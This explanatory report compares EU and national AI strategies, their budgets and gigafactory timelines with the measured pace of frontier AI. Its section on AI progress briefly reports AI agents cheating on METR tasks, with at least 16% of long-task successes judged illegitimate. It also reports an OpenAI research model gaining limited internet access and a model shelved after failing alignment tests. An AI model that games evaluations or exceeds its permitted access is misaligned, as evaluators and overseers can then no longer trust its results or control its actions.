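# Europe's strategies for transformative AI and the pace of frontier development

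## What counts as a European strategy on transformative AI?

European strategies on transformative AI are plans for how the European Union (EU), its 27 member states and neighbouring countries such as the United Kingdom should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) that could change economies, science and international politics very quickly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published AI strategies since 2018, and national governments have written their own. In 2025 and 2026 economists, former politicians and AI researchers added plans that treat the arrival of such systems within years as a serious possibility. The documents use different terms for advanced AI and only some are binding, which affects how their timetables compare with the speed of AI development.

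### Four terms for advanced AI

A group of economists, computer scientists and former politicians adopted the term "transformative AI" for *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). According to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026), they define it as AI that changes the basic structures of society (the economy, science, geopolitics) much faster than any earlier technology. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind, and a very capable system that nobody used would not qualify.

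Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers instead to ability compared with that of humans. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It acknowledges that other researchers use the term inconsistently, reject it, or prefer "transformative AI". *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), defines AGI somewhat differently, as AI that can perform a variety of real-world tasks with an efficiency and effectiveness comparable to human intelligence. A system that could run an accounts department but not unload a lorry might meet the first definition but not the second.

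Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The term is relative, so a model can drop off the frontier within months if a competitor releases a better one.

A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, is a legal category in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It means roughly a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the Act distinguishes such models from AI systems and places extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, even as the frontier shifts with every major release.

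The choice of term changes what a plan has to cover. Suppose a laboratory in California trains a model that can do most of the work of a software team, and sells access to it in Europe. A plan for general-purpose AI models would cover the laboratory's legal duties and who supervises them. A plan for frontier AI would also need to cover what happens if the laboratory, or the US government, withholds the next model from European customers. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* makes guaranteed access a central theme. A plan for AGI would require a judgement on whether the model has reached human level, and some provision for the people whose work it can do. A plan for transformative AI would have to cover the model even if the laboratory sold nothing in Europe, because foreign firms could use it to take European companies' markets and attackers could use it against European networks.

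The dates can also differ, because economic effects may come years after a new capability, while firms learn to use it, or before AGI, if a narrower system speeds up research. Two plans that both name 2030 may therefore refer to different events.

### Promises, laws, money and advice

Most of what people call the EU's AI strategy consists of political promises. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) is a typical example. It is a "communication", a paper that sets out Commission policy without creating legal duties for anyone else. It lists steps for the Commission to take and the quarter in which each is due. Missing a deadline would embarrass the Commission, but no company or government could sue over it.

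A communication also cannot give orders to member states. When the European Commission issued its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), five member states had a national AI strategy with its own budget, and the Commission "encouraged" the rest to write one by mid-2019. Each government could decide the form and contents of its strategy. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which promotes the use of AI in industry and public services, works similarly. It introduces no further AI legislation, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025) notes.

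The AI Act is legally binding. It is an EU regulation, which under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies in every member state without national legislation. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that individuals can rely on a regulation in ordinary national courts, and that it binds private companies as well as governments. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU when the results of their systems affect people inside it. It was the only regulation among the 13 AI governance documents that the same researchers analysed, which were issued between 2018 and 2025 by EU bodies, the United Nations and other international organisations. However, the Act mostly restricts what companies may do. European regulators can attach conditions to the sale of a model, but they cannot use the Act to make a company build a data centre in Europe or offer its best model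 there.

For that, governments need money or something to bargain with. The EU's long-term budget, the Multiannual Financial Framework, sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, and the next one will run from 2028 to 2034. Once it is in force, member states must pay their contributions and the Commission can fund programmes up to the ceilings, but private investors are not obliged to invest.

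Spending figures in a strategy are not necessarily budgeted money. The 2018 plan set a target of €20 billion of AI investment a year over the following decade. The European Commission expected about €7 billion of that to come from public authorities and the rest from business. It proposed at least €1 billion a year from the EU's own programmes, but a footnote in the plan's annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), made future EU contributions subject to later legislation, work programmes and yearly budgets.

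The length of the budget cycle explains some of the urgency in recent appeals. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from entrepreneurs and scientists, argues that whatever the 2028–2034 budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". This is a little too strong, since the EU revised its 2021–2027 framework midway, in 2024. But that revision needed the agreement of every member state, which nobody could count on.

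Independent blueprints have no formal authority, so governments and EU institutions can ignore them. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group behind one such blueprint, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was the editorial lead. The group took no funding or instructions from companies, governments or EU institutions, and it did not ask contributors to endorse the whole text. According to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026), the strategy contains more than 40 recommendations that member states and the Commission can take up.

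Such documents can change what officials discuss. "Europe 2031", a scenario published by a group of AI experts in June 2026, described a Europe economically and geopolitically marginalised within a few years. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), a workshop announcement, says the scenario prompted intense debate in European capitals. This is the organisers' own account, and it describes debate rather than policy decisions.

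Some advice from inside the institutions is easy to mistake for policy. In July 2026 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, published a report of findings from more than 100 experts, who recommended ambitious targets for 2030. The European Commission's announcement, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), includes a disclaimer that the report does not reflect the Commission's official position.

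Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, holds a similarly ambiguous place. On 30 November 2026 he gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a "blueprint" with recommendations up to 2030. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that the original plan was a conventional report in March 2027, but Snabe delivered early because AI was developing too fast to wait. His title helps get the blueprint considered in Brussels, but its targets become EU policy only if the Commission adopts them.

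### Who decides what

Turning advice into law takes several institutions. The Commission proposes almost all EU legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers represent national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a common text. The European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, sets the EU's general direction but does not pass laws.

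For most laws the Council needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can block a bill, since blocking normally takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the population. The AI Act passed this way, and a law to speed up permits for data centres could too.

Other decisions need every government's consent. These include tax measures, most foreign and security policy, and the Multiannual Financial Framework, which also requires the Parliament's approval. Any of the 27 governments could therefore veto a European tax break for AI research or a common diplomatic position on foreign restrictions on AI models.

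Member states keep most of the responsibility for defence, intelligence and national security. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act accordingly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Work on a dangerous new model is therefore split between the AI Office, which can demand information from the developer, and national agencies, which have much of the expertise on how an attacker might use the model but do not report to the EU.

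These rules help explain some of the proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...*, reports that the September 2026 group wants an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's strengths in the AI supply chain, above all the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Such an alliance would not have to wait for all 27 governments, but it would have to include the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, can act without these procedures but has no vote on EU law or the EU budget.

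### From spam filters to general AI, 2018–2025

The EU's common AI policy began with a declaration of cooperation in April 2018, which Golpayegani and colleagues say 25 countries signed. Later that month, the European Commission published its first AI strategy, which was based on investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. By December, the Commission was listing all member states and Norway as signatories of the declaration. The Coordinated Plan followed on 7 December.

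The plan defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. Its examples included spam filters, smart thermostats, translation tools and software that detects skin cancer, most of them built for a single job. According to the European Commission, the participating governments thought the plan might run until 2027 and agreed to review it every year because AI was changing economies and societies quickly. The next full version came out in April 2021, more than two years after the first.

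Meanwhile, the Commission had turned to ethics and then to law. It appointed a high-level expert group, which, according to the Commission, drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI and 33 policy and investment recommendations. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, without separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, as systems such as ChatGPT came into wide use. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

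The AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 was the first of these strategies to refer clearly to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members of the European Parliament had already noted in a 2017 resolution on robotics that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The 2025 plan tied the idea to the next generation of models, which the European Commission expected to bring a leap towards AGI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". This expectation was part of the Commission's case for AI gigafactories, planned computing sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The plan mentions AGI again in a passage on finance for growing companies, but neither passage gives a date for AGI or describes what Europe should do once it exists.

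Those lines seem to express only an expectation about where the technology is going, which helps to justify spending on computing power. PISM, however, reads the EU's 2025 plans as an attempt to develop AGI on the American model. Von der Leyen was more specific in a 2025 speech on the EU budget, which Negele and colleagues quote. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the new expectation was 2026.

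The table lists the main documents by date. The last column shows when each document's planning horizon ends, which runs from its adoption to its final target.

| Document | Date | Issuing body | Kind | Last target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Plan on AI | December 2018 | Commission, with member states | Official strategy | Possibly 2027 |
| AI Act | In force August 2024 | Parliament and Council | Law | No end date; duties phase in |
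| AI Continent Action Plan | April 2025 | Commission | Official strategy | 2035 (data centre capacity) |
| *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* | December 2025 | RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations | Independent advice | None; considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier |
| Expert Forum findings on frontier AI | July 2026 | AI Office, reporting experts' views | Commissioned advice | 2030 |
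| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | September 2026 | Independent expert group | Independent blueprint | 2030 |
| Snabe's blueprint, as reported by B.T. | November 2026 | EU envoy for industrial AI | Commissioned advice | 2030 |
| Multiannual Financial Framework 2028–2034 | Under negotiation in October 2026 | Council, with Parliament's consent | Budget | 2034 |

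## How fast is frontier AI moving?

Researchers judge the pace of frontier AI mainly by how often laboratories release leading models, how long a task those models can complete, and how much compute is used to train them. These measures can diverge because a company may release several small upgrades in a season, or train a much stronger model and keep it in-house. How quickly firms adopt AI is a separate question, and may matter more for a plan about economic change.

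### Release cycles

A release cycle is the time between the release of one leading model and the release of the same laboratory's next one. Through May 2026, the table uses dates from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, logs the date it published each result. Most of these dates fall somewhat after release because an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but the gaps between them should roughly match the gaps between releases. For later months, the table uses Anthropic's release announcements, reports by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

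| Date | Developer | Model | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR result |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | METR result |
| 3 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | METR result |
| 4 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | METR result |
| 20 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | METR result |
| 20 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | METR result |
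| 10 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | METR result |
| 15 April 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | METR result |
| 8 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | METR result |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | General release |
| 28 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Top ranking, while open to selected users only |
| 18 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Release |
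| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Release |

The METR dates give six gaps between successive models from the same company: 16, 49, 63, 71, 77 and 77 days. The median is 67 days. The true median for those months was probably lower, because METR had no results yet for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which were already public. The calculation excludes the rows after May because they leave out several models. As a check on the method, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the actual gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at two and a half months, slightly longer than the 63 days between METR's results.

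Google DeepMind moved faster than this in the autumn. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, an average of at most about 16 days between models. But frequent releases need not mean fast progress. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that as a coding agent it cost about half as much per task as comparable Claude models. The release made strong performance cheaper but did not advance the frontier. Frequent releases can also make large improvements less noticeable. Negele and colleagues cite research suggesting that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many observers still found GPT-5 disappointing, partly because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

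Safety problems slowed OpenAI during the same period. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers probably waited weeks rather than months for a new leading model. OpenAI says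 its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and it may shelve other models.

### Unreleased models

Public releases lag behind what laboratories can do. A laboratory trains a model, tests it and often lets its own researchers use it before customers can, so outsiders have usually not seen the strongest model. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training data that covered an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Pachocki warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of its own successors as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring models might not keep up.

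Independent testing adds more delay, because METR's policy is to publish a result once the model is public and the estimate is sound. If a company abandons a model, it may never enter the public record, but the company's researchers can apply what they learned from it to the next one.

The delay matters more if laboratories use unreleased models to build better ones. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help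 other developers (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure how much better each model is, which release dates do not show. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

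METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. It defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and use other tools. The agent attempts each task six times. Automatic tests score the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

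The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is exactly one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × 0.25^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1. The curve is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

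Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. Its original estimate for models from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, according to its January update (METR, 2026). The horizon has doubled faster in recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. By October 2026, METR's data gave about 129 days for the period since 2023 (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 7-fold if it doubles every 129 days.

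The trend is more certain than any single model's score. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 129 days, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks, and in May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating is also a bigger problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

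Two exercises by outside statisticians test how much these weaknesses matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

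Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This finding undermines comparisons with older models more than it does the recent trend, because the leading models are well past 30 minutes, where difficulty again rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

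### From benchmark tasks to use by firms

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do a person's daily job. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times resemble new hires more than experienced staff who know the project. Agents also did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to much longer and more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people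 at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for code that runs or a correct proof, but not for choosing a good research question.

Figures from inside OpenAI are similarly uneven. In November, its agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. If success falls with task length as in METR's curve, the 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours for this kind of work. On METR's tasks, models had probably reached a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more.

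In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that the famous trend lines are misleading. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's results give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. It relies on converting scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published equivalent data. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

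Even where agents do good work, total output may rise less. OpenAI's researchers now write more code and run more experiments with the help of agents, but the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as much, since research has many other bottlenecks. Other firms face more basic obstacles. A manufacturer that buys a model able to write a two-hour program still has to connect it to old databases, decide who checks the results and train its staff. Some of the surveys that Negele and colleagues reviewed in 2025 pointed to productivity gains from AI agents in office work, while others found negligible effects, and disorganised company data was a main reason.

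Some tools have nevertheless spread very quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early 2026. Revenue is evidence that customers find a tool worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

### Training compute and spending

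Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Laboratories seldom publish totals, so researchers estimate them from the number and speed of the chips and the length of the training run. Negele and colleagues estimate, using data up to 2025, that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Every eight months, better algorithms also halve the compute needed to reach the same performance, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in "effective compute" of roughly 14 times a year, close to the 15 times that the study reports.

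Compute is an input, and a company can waste it. Its advantage as a measure is that it helps predict the next few years, because companies have to order chips and build power supplies well in advance. Experts cited by Negele and colleagues expect training runs of 10^29 operations before 2030, about 1,000 times the largest in 2025. At a growth rate of five times a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 4.3 years, so this forecast roughly continues the trend.

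Electricity is the most likely obstacle to growth. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Money is another obstacle, because going from 1,000 to 10,000 chips may only require more servers in an existing building, but going from 100,000 to a million may require new power stations, and investors may want to see returns before paying for them. Negele and colleagues think growth could slow somewhat for these reasons, but still expect major increases before the end of the decade.

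Spending can rise more slowly than compute, because part of the growth in compute comes from better chips and longer training runs. But training is no longer the only large cost. According to Udinmwen, the compute bills for coding agents reached $23,000 a day for some top researchers at OpenAI. Estimates of training compute leave out this use, although it also contributes to progress if the agents' research is useful.

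### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasters combine these trends with judgement. Negele and colleagues gave 2030 to 2040 "or even earlier" as a plausible window for AGI after reviewing existing forecasts and considering whether a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms was likely to halt progress before then. They did not run a survey or build a forecasting model.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive vary widely. Leaders of AI companies suggested two to five years, but they have a commercial interest in the answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 25% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. In 2020, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away, but by late 2024 they gave it a 50% chance by 2031. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI separated forecasts based on explicit models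 from those based on judgement. The models implied an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date in the 2080s, while the judgement-based forecasts implied a 25% chance by 2030 and a median in the mid-2040s.

Negele and colleagues looked for obstacles to AI progress and found no firm reason to expect a halt. Training data was one possible obstacle, because by late 2024 developers were already using most of the good text on the internet. They have since found another source of data in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many solutions and learns from those that pass a check. This method may work poorly for skills that are hard to check. The absence of a known obstacle is only weak evidence that AGI is close, but it makes the shorter forecasts harder to dismiss.

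The study's literature review ended in November 2025. Since then, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, has repeatedly revised its dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's faster trend. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

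By August the group had come to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work, rather than time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

METR's report on Anthropic then prompted a much larger revision. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such AI would more than meet Negele and colleagues' definition of AGI, and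 would do so years before 2030.

These forecasts come from a few people who have long expected rapid progress, and they rest heavily on one assessment with most of its key evidence redacted. The group published quickly and acknowledged possible modelling errors. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. Progress may have surprised everyone, or the new estimate may be too high. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, a little later than these forecasts.

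Forecasters also disagree about what would happen after AI automates research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation sooner, but is less sure that it would cause runaway acceleration. More AI labour speeds up research only while there is enough compute to run the experiments. The doubling of pace at Anthropic suggests that compute has not yet been a severe constraint there, but Davidson thinks it could become one later.

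## What do the EU's own strategies plan, and by when?

The EU's own plans also centre on compute. Since April 2025 the Commission has published an action plan for AI, a strategy for using AI in industry, another for using it in science, and a bill on cloud services and data centres. In November 2026 it also received a blueprint from its envoy. Most of the money is to come from existing EU programmes, national governments and private investors. The largest building projects will not be ready before 2028.

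### The AI Continent Action Plan

The action plan of April 2025 covers computing, data, adoption by firms and public bodies, skills, and help with the AI Act. The European Commission expected "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence" because, over the previous two years, models had gone from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents.

Other parts of the plan fit better with slower change. The Commission noted that only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by 2024. It also cited a survey in which 15% of adult workers had received training in AI tools, although 61% would need new skills in the coming years. Its remedies include more university places in AI. A student who began a three-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2029, more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers. The degree might still be worth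 having, but the Commission did not explain why demand for specialists would continue if models matched human capabilities.

Nearly all of the plan's deadlines fell between April 2025 and the end of 2026, so most have now passed. The table compares the main commitments with what happened.

| Commitment | Deadline in the plan | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI and AI in Science strategies | Third quarter of 2025 | Adopted 8 October 2025 |
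| Data Union Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Adopted November 2025 |
| All selected AI factories fully operational | End of 2025 | 19 sites selected; work continued in July 2026 |
| Official call for AI gigafactories | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Opened 30 July 2026 |
| Proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act | End of March 2026 | Published June 2026 |
| Pilot phase of RAISE, a European AI research body | 2026 | Call for applicants open by February 2026 |
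| EU data centre capacity at least tripled | 2030 to 2032 | Not yet due |
| Data centre capacity that meets EU needs | 2035 | Not yet due |

The Commission published documents fairly punctually, between a week and about two months late, but physical infrastructure has taken longer. An AI factory is a supercomputing centre with machines suited to AI that also offers data, training and advice to start-ups and researchers. The Commission counted 13 AI factories when it wrote the plan. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU, participating countries and companies jointly fund supercomputers, announced six more that October (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

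Official accounts differ on how complete these sites are. The Commission's one-year stocktake, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, describes all 19 as "deployed". Months later, the EuroHPC JU said it was still overseeing their implementation. Some centres can probably offer services on older machines while they wait for new ones, which would make both descriptions partly true.

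The plan put total investment in these supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. About €700 million more would fund generative AI projects in fields such as manufacturing, health and cybersecurity. This money comes from two existing EU programmes, Digital Europe and the research programme Horizon Europe.

### InvestAI

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aims to "mobilise" €200 billion, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In EU budget language, "mobilised" money includes private money that public support is supposed to attract. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen said the EU would add €50 billion. As of late 2025, about €7 billion of the €200 billion was new public money.

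If that €7 billion had to attract the other €193 billion, each public euro would need to bring in about €28, whereas the gigafactory tender aims for roughly two private euros per public euro. The comparison is a little unfair to InvestAI, because many companies would presumably have invested without the EU's help. But this also makes the initiative's results hard to check. A cloud provider that already planned to build a €1 billion data centre could count it towards the total, even though InvestAI would have added nothing.

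The Commission has more direct control over the InvestAI Facility, which aims to raise €20 billion for AI infrastructure. It planned to define the facility with the European Investment Bank group by the end of 2025. Under the action plan's model, the EU and member states give grants to a gigafactory, private owners finance the rest, and the facility can take on some of the investors' risk. A public guarantee against part of the loss might persuade investors to lend to an untested site they would otherwise avoid.

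### AI gigafactories

In 2025 the Commission wanted up to five AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with at most 25,000 in the best AI factories. It hoped the gigafactories would train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

The call for bids to build AI gigafactories was due in the last quarter of 2025. The EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* later gave the date as "February 2026 or later", and the call opened at the end of July. The delay was probably partly legal, because the EuroHPC JU's mandate did not cover gigafactories until the Council extended it in 2026. By then the maximum number of sites had risen from five to seven.

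Industry-led consortia will build and run the AI gigafactories, and the EuroHPC JU and participating governments will buy computing time from them, making the public sector an "anchor customer" (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Guaranteed sales reduce the risk that a consortium spends billions and finds too few users, so banks and investors should be more willing to fund construction.

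According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, one part of the tender offers up to four projects as much as €500 million each from the EU, and the other offers three larger projects up to €1 billion each. If every site received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts combined EU and national funding at up to €10 billion, so national governments would have to contribute about €5 billion as well. The organisers expect at least €20 billion from private investors.

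The EuroHPC JU expects most of the public funding for AI gigafactories to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, so a consortium that starts building in 2027 will have to base its plans on money that the EU has not yet secured. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that each large project can get up to €200 million of EU funding in its first phase and up to €800 million in its second.

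National budgets have already delayed the smaller projects. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a deadline of 3 December for the large projects and 4 February 2027 for the others. It attributes the longer extension to the time member states need to complete their budget procedures and commit funds. Eighteen countries had signed up to the joint procurement, but their parliaments had not necessarily approved the money.

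The EuroHPC JU planned to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, around the second half of 2028. If laboratories keep releasing models at the median pace of early 2026, each leading company will release about eight in those 18 months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use about 11 times as much by the end of that period. Builders can offset some of this growth by waiting to order the newest chips, because the tender defines a site's size by its number of "most advanced" processors rather than by a fixed amount of computing power.

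That number has come down slightly. The tender asks for at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The action plan's figure for those factories is 25,000, so the minimum would be 75,000 to 100,000, and the large sites can open with about 50,000. Start-ups, researchers, public bodies and established firms will share the capacity, both to train models and to run them. A European company training a leading model would need the operator to reserve much of a site for it, perhaps for months.

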